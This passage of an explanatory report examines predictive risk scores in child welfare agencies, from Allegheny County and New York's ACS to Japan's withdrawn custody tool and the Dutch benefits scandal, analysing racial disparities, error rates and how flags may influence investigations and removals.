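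The randomized evaluation in Northampton County is more encouraging. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Jason Baron, Arkadev Ghosh and Richard Lombardo, covers 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors who saw the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and arranged more services for them, while little changed for lower-risk families. Baron called the tool "our model" when he spoke to StateScoop, so the researchers may have helped to build it as well as test it. Later reports fell, which he takes as a sign that children were safer. Hospital records would be a stronger test, because a child in foster care can still be taken to an emergency room.

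## Do the errors fall more heavily on some families?

A tool can make children safer on average and still be wrong more often about some groups of families than others. Agencies treated those groups differently long before they had scores, so a gap seen after an agency adopts a tool may have existed before it.

### Gaps that existed without a score

Black children in the United States are 88 percent more likely than white children to go through a CPS investigation before they turn 18, and more than twice as likely to enter foster care, according to research that Rittenhouse and colleagues cite. Allegheny County's population is 13.5 percent Black, but about half of its general protective reports, the ones that staff can screen out, involve a Black child. Before the county launched its tool in August 2016, the share of these reports that staff investigated was 10.9 percentage points higher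 for Black children than for white children.

Some of that gap may reflect real differences in the danger to children. The gap shrinks to 6.4 points when the researchers compare reports with similar allegations, callers, children and risk scores. But adjusting for the score can also hide bias, because the score is based partly on a family's earlier contact with the agency.

Researchers disagree about the causes. Several studies found that doctors were more likely to report a suspicious injury if the child was Black and more likely to miss abuse if the child was white. In the GroupLens study, an Allegheny caseworker described a white fifteen-year-old who needed nine root canals. His dentist had spent five years trying to get him to come in but never reported the family, which the caseworker attributed to the boy's race. But the national gap in confirmed abuse is roughly in line with the gaps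 in infant mortality and low birth weight, which suggests that poverty and poor health drive all of them. In some studies, the gaps shrink or reverse when researchers compare families with similar incomes.

Jason Baron, the Duke economist who evaluated the Northampton County tool, and his colleagues compared Michigan hotline calls about children with the same potential for later maltreatment. Calls about Black children were 55 percent more likely to end in foster care. Call screeners accounted for at most 19 percent of that difference, so even a tool that removed all bias at the hotline would leave most of the difference.

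### How an equally accurate flag produces unequal errors

Suppose a county receives reports on 1,000 children in each of two groups and flags some of them as high risk. In both groups, 40 percent of flagged children and 10 percent of unflagged children enter care within two years, so a flag indicates the same risk in either group. But families in Group A have more of the records that predict removal, so the county flags 500 children in Group A and 200 in Group B.

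| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and entered care | 200 | 80 |
| Flagged and stayed home | 300 | 120 |
| Not flagged and entered care | 50 | 80 |
| Not flagged and stayed home | 450 | 720 |
| Share of children who stayed home that the county had flagged (false positive rate) | 300 of 750, or 40 percent | 120 of 840, or 14 percent |
| Share of children who entered care that the county had not flagged (false negative rate) | 50 of 250, or 20 percent | 80 of 160, or 50 percent |

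Among children who would have stayed home anyway, those in Group A are nearly three times as likely to be flagged as those in Group B. In Group B, the flag misses half of the children who are removed.

This isn't a quirk of the numbers. Let r be the share of a group's children who enter care, v the share of flagged children who do, and c the share of removals that the flag catches. Then

false positive rate = (r / (1 − r)) × ((1 − v) / v) × c

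For Group A, the false positive rate is 0.333 × 1.5 × 0.8, or 40 percent. If v and c are the same in both groups but r is not, the false positive rates must differ, unless the flag is never wrong. Alexandra Chouldechova, who later studied the Allegheny tool, published this result in 2017.

The county could equalize the false positive rates by flagging only about 180 of the 500 high-risk children in Group A. But it would then miss 71 percent of the removals in that group, and about 320 children would go unflagged despite having the same risk as flagged children in Group B. A critic who objects to unequal false positive rates and a developer who replies that a score means the same for everyone can therefore both be right. False positives matter more when a flag triggers an investigation, while failing to flag a family matters more when it triggers an offer of childcare.

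### When the agency's own actions supply the answers

Caseworkers and judges decide who enters care, so the example's figures reflect their judgments as well as the children's circumstances. Suppose that 75 of the 200 flagged children who entered care in Group A were safe, and that caseworkers would have left them at home if they had belonged to Group B. Then only 125 of the 500 flagged children in Group A, or 25 percent, were in danger, compared with 40 percent in Group B. The records would still show that 40 percent of flagged children in each group entered care, so an auditor who relied on them would conclude that the flag was equally accurate.

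Screening distorts the records too. A child in danger whom nobody visits will probably stay home, so an audit will count the decision not to investigate as correct. If a visit leads to help that keeps a family together, the audit will count that family as a false positive. When staff investigate one group more often than another, these mistakes bias the comparison between the groups.

### The score on its own and the staff who used it

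Chouldechova and the tool's developers included a fairness audit in their 2018 case study, but the audit predates the model that the county introduced that November. The 2022 dispute concerned the same early version. In the GroupLens study, Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues compared the decisions Allegheny's staff made between August 2016 and May 2018 with those that would have resulted from using the score alone. Under their hypothetical rule, the county would investigate every child who scored 15 or more and nobody else. They chose 15 because the county's screen labels scores of 15 and above as "high", and because roughly as many children would be investigated under the rule as the staff investigated.

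Following the rule would have meant investigating 71 percent of Black children and 51 percent of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Staff who could see the score investigated 62 percent of Black children and 53 percent of white children, a gap of 9 points. Before the launch, the gap had been 11.3 points. The rule's gap was larger than the staff's at every threshold the researchers tried, though it was close to its largest at a threshold of 15.

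Staff screened out 22 percent of all Black children and 18 percent of all white children, although following the rule would have meant investigating them. They investigated another 13 percent of all Black children and about 19 percent of all white children, although following the rule would have meant screening them out.

In July 2021 the researchers watched and interviewed 13 screeners and supervisors to find out why. Nine of them thought the score was too high for families with many public records. One caseworker saw no use in investigating the family of a boy who was already locked up, though the report had a score of 20. Several staff said they never considered race. Five said they did, to account for callers who report Black families too readily. A supervisor said the narrower gap was "not the intention, just the outcome".

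On April 19, 2022, county employees told the researchers that they had used the wrong files. Some children appeared under more than one identification number, and the county had a better way of excluding families with an open case. The county sent new data on April 27. Two days later, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) published the new results in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

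The number of child records fell from 51,750 to 35,697, but the main finding held, with a gap of 17.9 points under the rule and 7.1 points for staff who saw the score. Other results changed. In the first analysis, the rule was right more often than the staff, by 51.0 to 46.5 percent. In the second, the staff were right more often, by 50.4 to 48.4 percent. Being right meant predicting a removal within two years or another report within two months. The gap before the launch was also 7.8 points instead of 11.3, so the improvement after the launch shrank from 2.3 points to 0.7.

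The county usually answers critics by saying that staff can override the tool, and that answer applies to this comparison too. Rittenhouse and colleagues fairly call the score-only rule purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to work without people. The rule's larger gap also isn't proof of bias, since it could partly reflect real differences in danger.

But a milder version of the rule did exist. A high enough score led to a "mandatory screen-in" label, a default that only a supervisor could override. In the corrected data, 32.5 percent of Black children and 20.8 percent of white children had scores high enough for the label.

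### Allegheny before and after the tool

The fullest study of whether the tool changed the racial gap is by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool, still work with the county, and disclose interests in a data analytics company. Rittenhouse, at the University of Texas at Austin, discloses no such tie. The paper appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, and other researchers can request the data from the county.

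The researchers used 79,725 general protective reports from January 2010 to September 2019. They counted a report as Black if it named any Black child, and as white if it named a white child and no Black child. They then compared how the two investigation rates changed after August 2016:

change in the gap = change for Black reports − change for white reports

Before any adjustments, the share of reports that staff investigated fell by about 4.0 percentage points for Black children after the launch and by 0.7 points for white children. The gap therefore narrowed by 3.3 points, from 10.9 to 7.6. After adjusting for the allegations, the callers, the children and the score, the researchers found that a gap of 6.4 points narrowed by 3.1 points, or 48 percent.

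The tool caused this change only if the gap would otherwise have stayed the same. The researchers saw no consistent trend in the gap before the launch. It dropped sharply in 2016 but then rebounded, so the overall effect may not have lasted. Among reports scoring from 18 to 20, the 9.2-point gap fell by 6.0 points and stayed lower. Investigations of these reports rose, so the gap narrowed at least partly because staff investigated more white families.

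The researchers knew of no other change to screening at the time of the launch. But the county changed its rules on short visits when it introduced the tool. The new rules could have widened or narrowed the gap, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effect from the tool's.

### The gap in removals

Investigators don't see the score, so the tool can affect removals only by changing which families they visit. Before the tool launched, the share of children who entered care within three months of a report was 3.7 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. In a simple before-and-after comparison, that gap narrowed by 1.9 points.

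Other changes, such as a new agency policy, may also have affected removals. To account for this, the researchers used abuse reports, which the county investigates regardless of score, as a comparison group. The racial gap narrowed by 1.7 points more among general protective reports than among abuse reports, a difference equal to 48 percent of the earlier gap.

This estimate is less certain than the one for investigations. A 95 percent interval would run from a decrease of about 3.5 points to a very slight increase. The county no longer had its abuse reports from before 2015, so the researchers had only 19 months of comparison data from before the launch.

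A smaller gap could mean that agencies removed fewer Black children, more white children, or both. The unadjusted figures imply that the removal rate fell by about 1.4 percentage points after reports about Black children and rose by about half a point after reports about white children. People who think agencies remove too many children would welcome only the first of these changes.

### False positives and negatives in Allegheny

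Rittenhouse and colleagues define a false negative as a report that staff screened out although a child on it entered care within six months. They define a false positive in two ways, as an investigation after which no child entered care within six months and as an investigation that confirmed no allegation. The percentages appear to be shares of all reports, so they aren't comparable with the rates in the two-group example.

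| Error | White reports, before | White reports, after | Black reports, before | Black reports, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screened out, but a child entered care | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Investigated, but no child entered care | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| Investigated, but no allegation confirmed | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

Every kind of error became less common for both groups, which is the researchers' main evidence that the gap did not narrow at children's expense. But Black families still bore more needless investigations and more missed removals, by nearly the same margin as before. Investigations that were needless by the foster care definition were 5.8 points more common for Black reports before the tool and 5.6 points more common after it. The difference in missed removals stayed at 1.5 points, and the difference in investigations that confirmed nothing fell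 from 3.1 points to 2.4.

If the table covers the same reports, most of the 3.3-point narrowing in the investigation gap must have come from investigations that ended in a removal, because the gap in fruitless investigations barely changed.

Some of the fall in missed removals may have had nothing to do with better screening. A child whom staff screened out counts as missed only if later removed, and removals were becoming rarer. Removals followed 5.4 percent of reports over the whole period and 4.7 percent from 2015 onwards. Abuse reports can't serve as a check on this fall, because the county never screens them out. They do support the finding on false positives, which rose among abuse reports but fell among the others.

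The average also obscures a trade-off among the highest-scoring reports, where staff missed fewer removals but carried out more investigations that led to none. The researchers think this was worthwhile, because a missed child may suffer serious harm and a visit may bring help even if the child stays at home. Parents who regard an investigation as a serious harm could weigh these results differently.

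The tool seems to have made screeners more alike in how they treated Black and white families. Among 29 screeners who had handled at least 20 reports both before and after the launch, a few had investigated Black families far more often than white ones before it. Afterwards, the racial gap varied much less from screener to screener. This is some evidence that a shared score restrains the most biased staff, though training or supervision could have a similar effect.

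The study ends a month before the county widened its low-risk protocol, which makes screening out the default. In the corrected data for the 2016 version, 24 percent of white children and 10 percent of Black children were labeled low-risk. If the current model's scores follow a similar pattern, the wider protocol spares white families a visit more often than Black families, and may also miss more white children in danger.

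### Small groups in the Colorado trial

Only 170 (about 4 percent) of the 4,681 children in Grimon and Mills's randomized trial were Black, so its results for Black children are much less certain than its main result.

Without the score, teams investigated Black children about 20 percentage points more often than other children. The teams were nearly twice as likely to investigate a Black child as another child with the same score. There was no such gap for Hispanic children, girls or families who received food stamps, which the researchers used as a sign of low income.

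The largest change was among Black children with scores in the lower half. Teams investigated them far more often than other low-scoring children without the score, but at about the same rate with it. Grimon and Mills put the original gap at 60 percentage points. That seems inconsistent with the 20-point gap across all scores, and they may have meant 60 percent. They suggest that a low score led teams to reconsider an assumption about Black families. This is plausible, but some of the groups they compared had as few as 23 children. Siblings share one decision, so that could be only about ten households.

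The score lowered the investigation rate for Black children overall by about 13 points, though this estimate is imprecise. The researchers saw no increase in harm among low-scoring Black children, but there were too few of them to rule one out. Even so, the result, from a county where no default applied, is evidence against the concern that a score would lead to more unnecessary investigations of Black families.

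The researchers also compared later hospital visits. Without the score, the harm index was higher for Black and Hispanic children, girls and children in families on food stamps. With it, these gaps were 50 to 80 percent smaller, but the reductions could be due to chance. Grimon and Mills reported a highly significant joint result in earlier drafts, but withdrew it after tracing it to a problem with a statistics command.

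They then asked what a policymaker with no prior view should conclude. They assumed that the tool was equally likely to have any effect on a gap, from shrinking it by 200 percent to widening it by 200 percent, and updated that assumption with the trial data. The data mostly rule out a wider gap for ethnicity, sex and income, but not for race.

### Unequal errors and worse decisions than before

A tool's errors can fall more heavily on one group even if the staff it assists treated that group worse without it. The Allegheny studies give three versions of the gap between Black and white investigation rates:

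| Percentage-point gap | Staff before the tool | Staff with the score | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroupLens, original data | 11.3 | 9.0 | 20.0 |
| Stapleton and colleagues, corrected data | 7.8 | 7.1 | 17.9 |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | 10.9 | 7.6 | Not estimated |

The first two rows count children from 2015 onwards, while the last counts reports from 2010 onwards, so the levels aren't strictly comparable. All three show a slightly or moderately smaller gap once staff had the score. There is no sign in Allegheny that giving staff the tool widened the gap in investigations, though there is good evidence that the gap would have widened if staff had simply obeyed the score.

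A county deciding whether to keep its tool should therefore care most about the first two columns. The last column also matters if the county is deciding how strictly to tie investigations to the score, because a stricter rule moves decisions closer to what that column shows.

Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the gap narrowed most among high-scoring reports, where the default applies, and they credit the default with much of the improvement. This is compatible with the previous finding. If staff investigated every child with a "mandatory" label, there would be no racial gap in investigations among those children. But the label covered a larger share of Black children, so the rule would still send investigators to a larger share of Black families.

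Comparing a tool with unaided staff also can't show whether the tool's remaining errors are acceptable. If staff were wrong about Black families too often in 2015, a tool that is wrong slightly less often is an improvement but may still be unfair, and that unfairness matters more as the action becomes harsher.

### Disability and poverty

None of these studies measured errors by disability. The ACLU found that a behavioral health record can raise a score, so the model can score otherwise identical people differently, but this doesn't show how often the model is wrong about them.

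The errors would be hard to measure because Allegheny's records would show no condition for a parent who sees a private therapist. If caseworkers remove children from disabled parents too readily, those removals would make mistaken flags look correct, as in Group A. An audit would need a measure of harm from outside the agency and better records of who has a disability. The model in the Colorado trial leaves out disability, race and ethnicity, but other records could act as proxies for them.

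There is slightly more evidence on poverty. In the trial, teams investigated families on food stamps at about the same rate as other families with similar scores, which offers limited reassurance. Grimon and Mills also estimate that a score-only rule would have led to more visits to low-income families without reducing harm to their children more than the teams' own choices did.

Allegheny disputes that its first model simply penalized the poor. According to a county document that the GroupLens researchers cite, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45 percent of families, compared with similar families without benefits. A supervisor told the researchers that other records linked to poverty, such as public mental health care or a criminal history, could still raise the score. The county has since dropped benefit records from the model, so the 45 percent figure doesn't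 describe the current version.

The opposite error, a misleadingly low score for a better-off family with few public records, may go unnoticed if staff screen out the report. Researchers could check for it using hospital records, because hospitals treat children whether or not their parents use public services. Among children with the same low scores, they could see whether those with few public records are more likely to arrive later with serious injuries.

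## Can a flag lead to a child's removal?

A flag can make a child's removal more likely, because it can be the reason an investigation starts, and agencies rarely take a child from a family they haven't investigated. But in Allegheny County, the investigators who visit families don't see the risk score, and a judge must approve any removal that lasts.

### From an extra visit to an extra removal

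The size of this effect depends on how much the flag raises the chance of an investigation and how often the extra investigations end in a removal:

extra removals = flagged families × rise in the chance of an investigation × share of the extra investigations that end in removal

In Allegheny, the share of flag-eligible reports that staff investigated rose by 12 percentage points after the launch. If the flag caused the whole increase, it added 120 investigations for every 1,000 flagged families. No study has counted how many of those investigations led to a removal, so this table shows results for three assumed shares.

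| Share of the extra investigations that end in removal | Extra removals per 1,000 flagged families |
|---|---|
| 3 percent | 4 |
| 10 percent | 12 |
| 47 percent | 56 |

The 3 percent figure is a rough estimate for New York City. ACS, the city's child welfare agency, removed 1,374 children in 2023, according to *This Wound Is Still Fresh* (2025), a report by The Bronx Defenders, public defenders who represent parents. ACS carries out about 50,000 investigations a year, according to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), the city's yearly list of its software tools. The share of investigations that end in removal is probably lower than 3 percent because ACS removes more than one child from some families.

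In the Allegheny developers' test data, 47 percent of reports qualifying for a flag led to a removal within two years. That figure is almost certainly too high for this purpose, because it includes removals that followed later reports and comes from families whom staff chose to investigate without any flag. Their cases were presumably more alarming than those investigated only because of a flag. The 10 percent figure is a guess between the two. At 10 percent, a flag would add 1.2 percentage points to a family's chance of losing a child.

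An agency with a fixed number of investigators has to cancel other visits to make time for flagged families. If it cancels 120 visits to low-scoring families, and 3 percent of those would have ended in removal, the net increase is about 8 removals instead of 12. Total removals can also fall, as they did in Allegheny after the county launched its screening tool, although other changes may explain that.

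The calculation doesn't show whether the 12 removals were justified. If nine of the children were in danger, the flag helped protect those nine and led to the needless removal of the other three. If only three were in danger, it helped protect three and led to nine needless removals. Critics and supporters of scores could agree on the total and still disagree about whether the flag did any good.

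A flag on an open investigation has a more direct effect, because the investigation has already started. Suppose 1,000 flagged families are under investigation and 10 percent of them would have a child removed without the flag. If the flag makes supervisors cautious enough to raise that share to 13 percent, the agency removes children from 30 more families. That is more than twice the 12 in the earlier example, although staff changed their decisions in only 3 percent of cases instead of 12 percent. Northampton County's supervisors saw scores at this stage, and the federal Administration for Children and Families hopes flags at this stage will speed up placements.

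### New York's severe-harm model

ACS flags open investigations too, but it uses the score only to choose which cases its quality assurance unit reviews. According to Vice, ACS introduced the model in May 2018, after public anger over the 2017 deaths of two young children whom it had known about but not removed.

The model runs on the tenth day of an investigation. It estimates each child's chance of being the subject of a confirmed allegation of physical or sexual abuse within the next 24 months. The investigation's score is the highest among its children. The unit reviews about 3,000 investigations a year, or 6 percent of the total, starting with the highest scores.

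"Severe harm" is a caseworker's finding. Such a finding is closer than a removal to what ACS wants to prevent, but it is still the agency's own decision. Anjana Samant, a lawyer at the ACLU, told Vice that the model depends on the assumption that those findings were mostly accurate. She also warned that the model could put pressure on staff to confirm an allegation.

ACS has changed the model over time. Weiner and Chor (2019), in *Using Predictive Analytics to Inform Child Welfare Preventive Services*, described a version with about 200 predictors, including the child's race. Documents obtained by The Markup describe 279 variables. Race is not among them, but the family's neighborhood is, and ACS concedes that location can partly stand in for race. The variables also include the mother's age, a caretaker's physical and mental health, and the length in minutes of calls about the child.

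In 2025 ACS retrained the model on investigations from 2012 to 2022, so the figure of 279 may describe an older version. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2025), the previous edition of the city's list, gives the earlier training period as April 2014 to April 2016. The new training records include more than four years in which reviewers were already looking at the highest-scoring cases. If those reviews made staff more likely to confirm later allegations, the model could be part of the kind of feedback loop the ACLU warned about in Allegheny.

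The 2025 update also extended the model to families on CARES, the city's version of alternative response. ACS says it has been sending more cases to that track and needs to identify the risk of severe harm there too. ACS can now review a family more closely because of its score, even if it thought the family suitable for the gentler response. The city does not say whether a review can move the family back to an ordinary investigation.

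### What a reviewer can order

In the city's list, ACS describes the review as a check on paperwork and practice. If reviewers find that investigators skipped a required step, they contact the field office and follow up until someone has done it.

ACS's spokesperson, Marisa Kaufman, gave The Markup a broader description. She said a senior specialist can order extra interviews, referrals to services, and consultations with clinical experts or the agency's lawyers. The lawyers are the closest link between a flag and a removal because they take cases to court. The specialist doesn't order a removal, but each extra interview can turn up evidence for a petition, and a lawyer who reads the file may see a case that the caseworker had not planned to bring.

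A more thorough investigation can also clear a family, for example if the investigator calls the pediatrician and learns that a bruise has an innocent explanation. Without data on what happens to reviewed families, it is impossible to tell which effect is larger.

According to the city's list, neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the scores, which usefully prevents anyone from quoting a number in a meeting. But reviewers know how the unit chooses its cases, so they can infer that any family they review scored near the top. An investigator called to a meeting by a senior specialist could probably guess the same, although ACS doesn't tell caseworkers about flags.

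Parents and their lawyers have little information about whether ACS used an algorithmic tool in their case. Nila Natarajan of Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents against ACS, told The Markup that nothing in the evidence ACS hands over suggests that it used one. For *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System*, Washington (2025) interviewed 13 Black parents whom ACS had investigated, and only two knew that the agency used algorithms. The sample is too small to estimate how many parents know, but the result is consistent with Natarajan's account.

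In May 2021, the journalist Todd Feathers asked ACS for its lists of variables, accuracy studies and staff guidelines (*Child welfare predictive analytics systems*, 2021). ACS postponed its response eleven times, the last time until December 29, 2022. It then released twelve documents and withheld others, mostly because it considered them internal agency material. A parent facing a hearing within days could not wait that long.

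### How often the flags are wrong

Most flags are wrong, as ACS's internal audit acknowledged, and Weiner and Chor's figures for the earlier version of the model show why. Among about 200,000 children in investigations that ended in 2013 and 2014, 5.7 percent were later the subject of a confirmed allegation of severe harm. Flagging the riskiest 15 percent or so would have flagged half of these children and 12 percent of the others, who would have made up most of those flagged.

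For 1,000 children, the calculation is:

- children with a later finding: 57, of whom the model flags about 28
- children without one: 943, of whom the model flags about 113
- share of flags that are right: 28 of 141, or about 20 percent

A flag was therefore right one time in five, compared with about one time in 18 for a child picked at random. ACS reviews a smaller group than this, so its flags should be right more often, but according to the audit they are still right less than half the time.

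The agency's best argument is that it would have to choose 3,000 cases with or without the model. If that is right, the model mostly changes which families get a review, not how many. The audit found that the model predicted harm better than the criteria ACS had used before, such as whether the child was under one or a caretaker had abused drugs or alcohol. ACS also told the state comptroller that the model identified risk better than experienced caseworkers, with fewer false positives and fairer results across racial groups.

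The comptroller's 2023 audit weakens the claim about fairness. ACS said it routinely tested for bias but could not produce logs of the tests. ACS's internal audit found "substantial variation across race/ethnic groups", according to Defector, which ACS attributes partly to real differences between the groups and partly to bias. A wrong flag may lead only to some extra questions for a family, but families who already face more investigations would bear more of that burden if they are also flagged more often.

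### The study that ACS has not done

ACS has not studied whether its reviews affect removals and says an experiment isn't feasible. But it could run one without adding reviews by taking its 6,000 highest-scoring cases in a year, instead of 3,000, and reviewing a random half.

Suppose that 8 percent of these families would lose a child without a review and 10 percent with one. ACS would remove children from about 240 of 3,000 unreviewed families and about 300 of 3,000 reviewed ones. A study of that size would have roughly a three-in-four chance of detecting the difference. An effect half as large would take about four years to detect with the same probability. Leaving some high-risk families without a review is a drawback, but ACS could keep reviewing the most extreme cases and randomly assign reviews only among the rest.

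The model can't affect the fastest removals, because ACS doesn't score a case until the tenth day. The Bronx Defenders describe a toddler who pulled a pan of hot grease onto himself in August 2022 while his mother was cooking. ACS filed a neglect petition seven days later and placed him in foster care, although his doctors found his mother's account credible. A judge later dismissed the case, and the boy went home after six months. In January 2024, five days into an investigation of a swelling on a baby's forehead, ACS asked to place her in care, but a judge let her stay with her parents the same day.

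Defenders naturally choose cases that make ACS look bad, but given the dates, no score from those investigations could have influenced either decision. If the reviews affect removals, the effect should appear in slower cases, where ACS spends weeks interviewing people before it decides whether to go to court. A study that counted all removals together could miss it.

### Six tools by 2026

The severe-harm model is no longer the only tool ACS uses. In its March 2026 list, the city reported that ACS used six tools during 2025, up from four the year before.

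| Tool | What it predicts | What ACS does with it | First used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated Safety Analysis Protocol (the severe-harm model) | A confirmed allegation of physical or sexual abuse within 24 months | Chooses open cases for review | May 2018 |
| Prevention Score Card | A confirmed finding of maltreatment within 24 months | Groups service providers by their families' risk, so that it can compare them fairly | September 2021 |
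| Housing Prioritization | An application for homeless shelter within 12 months | Helps decide which families get 100 housing vouchers | April 2023 |
| Caseloads Projection | The number of open investigations in each borough | Assigns new caseworkers | July 2024 |
| Service Utilization Model | Which families have the lowest risk of a later finding | Shows managers which low-risk families have stayed in services for a long time | January 2025 |
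| Family Team Conference Model | A confirmed finding of maltreatment within 24 months | Sends ACS specialists to meetings with higher-risk families | February 2025 |

The tools differ greatly in how much pressure they can put on a family. Caseloads Projection doesn't score families. A high score for housing can help parents, and might even prevent a removal that bad housing would have contributed to. Several parents in *Calculated Risks* (Washington, 2026) reported that a flag from ACS had raised their priority for public housing.

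The Family Team Conference Model is the new tool that could most plausibly contribute to a removal. It scores children about 100 days after their family starts what the city calls prevention services, such as therapy or parenting help. Senior staff use the scores to decide which families should have an ACS specialist at their next planning meeting. The specialist may suggest more or different help, but anything worrying that the specialist hears could lead to a new investigation.

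These services are officially voluntary. One mother told Washington that, within days of the start of her investigation, ACS gave her a choice of services, services with court supervision, or removal of her child. She chose services. A parent in her position can hardly refuse the planning meeting, so a flag at that point affects someone who has already accepted services under threat.

Accepting help also produces data about a family. Parents told Washington that they signed medical releases in emergency rooms and hospital beds without understanding them. At least 70 of the data points in ACS's model of repeat maltreatment come from assessments that caseworkers fill in while families receive services, and at least 21 more record enrollments in therapy programs. A mother who tells a caseworker about her depression in order to get treatment may therefore raise her own score.

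Outside oversight has grown more slowly than the number of tools. When the comptroller asked whether the public could complain about the severe-harm model, ACS answered that "there would be no basis for a complaint", because the model only sets priorities for staff. The comptroller found in an August 2026 follow-up report that the city had only partly carried out his recommendations and still had no formal process for public concerns about AI, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A law required the city to open an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, with a complaints process, by June. City Hall said in July that it had budgeted for six positions, but by late August it had announced nothing more.

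### Japan's score for temporary custody

Japan's government went further than New York and built a tool to help staff decide when to remove a child from the family. Under Japanese law, a child consultation center, the local body that handles abuse reports, can do this by taking the child into temporary custody, in principle for up to two months. *A look back at media coverage of AI for child abuse assessment* (Kishimoto and Kudo, 2025), a research note from Osaka University, describes how the Children and Families Agency developed the software.

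The project cost about 1 billion yen from fiscal 2021 on. The developers trained the model on about 5,000 records of past abuse cases. Staff filled in 91 items, such as whether and where the child was injured. The tool then returned scores from 0 to 100, including one for the need for temporary custody and one for the risk of further abuse.

In fiscal 2024, consultation centers in ten local governments tried it on 100 past cases, and their senior staff judged the custody scores.

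| Senior staff's view of the custody score | Cases out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Too low | 41 |
| Too high | 13 |
| Range too wide to be useful | 8 |
| No doubt raised | 38 |

Press accounts presented these 62 doubtful scores as an error rate. *Japan postpones deploying AI tool to detect child abuse* (Sakamaki, 2025) reported that the tool was incorrect in about 60 percent of cases. But the test measured disagreement with senior staff, not what later happened to the children, so some of the disputed scores may have been right. Some staff may also have known the outcomes of the old cases they were judging.

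The test is still good evidence that the tool was unfit for use. Staff thought scores were too low three times as often as too high, and some of the low scores came in serious cases. The likely cause is that, for most items, staff could enter only whether something was present, so a small bruise and extensive injuries could look the same. An official told reporters that important items, such as a child's weight loss, were missing. Adding more questions would have meant more typing for staff who were already short of time.

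The agency concluded that few centers would use the tool and that it might lead staff to make wrong decisions. It postponed the release because a custody decision can determine whether a child lives. It published this in December 2024, but the story became widely known only the following March. The agency now plans a tool that learns from written case notes, along with speech software that transcribes and summarizes interviews.

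Kishimoto and Kudo argue that agencies should decide in advance what results would make them stop a project, because Japanese officials find it hard to admit that a program has failed. The trial worked in this case because staff in ten places could object before the tool was used on a real family. American agencies that want flags to influence placements could run the same kind of trial on closed cases, preferably with a better test of whether the staff or the tool was right.

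### The death in Mie prefecture

Many people in Japan connected the canceled release with the earlier death of a four-year-old girl in Tsu, Mie prefecture, in May 2023. Police later arrested her mother on suspicion of causing the fatal injuries. The Japan Times (2023) reported that the prefecture had decided not to take the girl into custody "based on an artificial intelligence assessment". The software, which Mie had used since 2020, had given her case a score of 39 percent.

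Kishimoto and Kudo write that the girl's nursery reported suspected abuse in February 2022. Staff at the consultation center decided against custody because the bruises were slight, they couldn't tell whether abuse had caused them, and the mother seemed willing to accept guidance. They ran the software the day after making that decision. The girl died more than a year later, and nobody had updated the software's figure because staff had not managed to meet the mother and daughter again.

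A review panel reported in March 2024 that staff had hardly used the AI's analysis in their decision. The login records showed no sign that the caseworker or her superiors had looked at it that day. The case is therefore not an example of automation bias, although a low figure could have reassured staff afterwards. The panel thought Mie prefecture should make better use of the software, and the prefecture responded by telling staff to check the AI's risk assessment every time.

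It is far from clear that checking would have saved her. The 39 percent was the share of similar past cases in which staff had taken the child into custody, not an estimate of her danger. A team could have taken it as support for leaving her at home, since staff had not removed the child in most such cases, or as a warning. Across Japan in fiscal 2022, centers handled 214,843 abuse cases and took children into custody for abuse 29,860 times, or about 14 percent. Mie's own average may have been different, but 39 percent was high by that standard.

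The more serious failure was that staff did not see the girl for more than a year. Even an accurate score from February 2022 could not show what was happening to her in May 2023. Shelter space may also limit what a high score can achieve. Mie's two temporary shelters could hold 35 children in total, and Kishimoto and Kudo note that centers often can't take a child into custody because the shelters are full.

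### The Dutch benefits scandal

A flag can also come from an agency outside child protection. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded large repayments. It had selected some of them for checks using a risk model that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. In October 2021, Statistics Netherlands reported that authorities had placed more than 1,000 children of affected parents in care.

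In a 2022 study, Statistics Netherlands found no evidence that the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had made child protection measures more likely, although a family that suddenly owes tens of thousands of euros may lose its home, and the parents may separate or fall ill. The study compared affected families with similar families whom the scandal had not touched. Affected families did face such measures more often than the average Dutch family, but many had already been in a vulnerable position.

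The study is a good reason not to attribute all these placements to an algorithm. But it compared groups, so it can't rule out that debt was decisive for particular families. It also looked at everyone the scandal harmed, whether a model or an official had picked them out, so it can't isolate the algorithm's effect.
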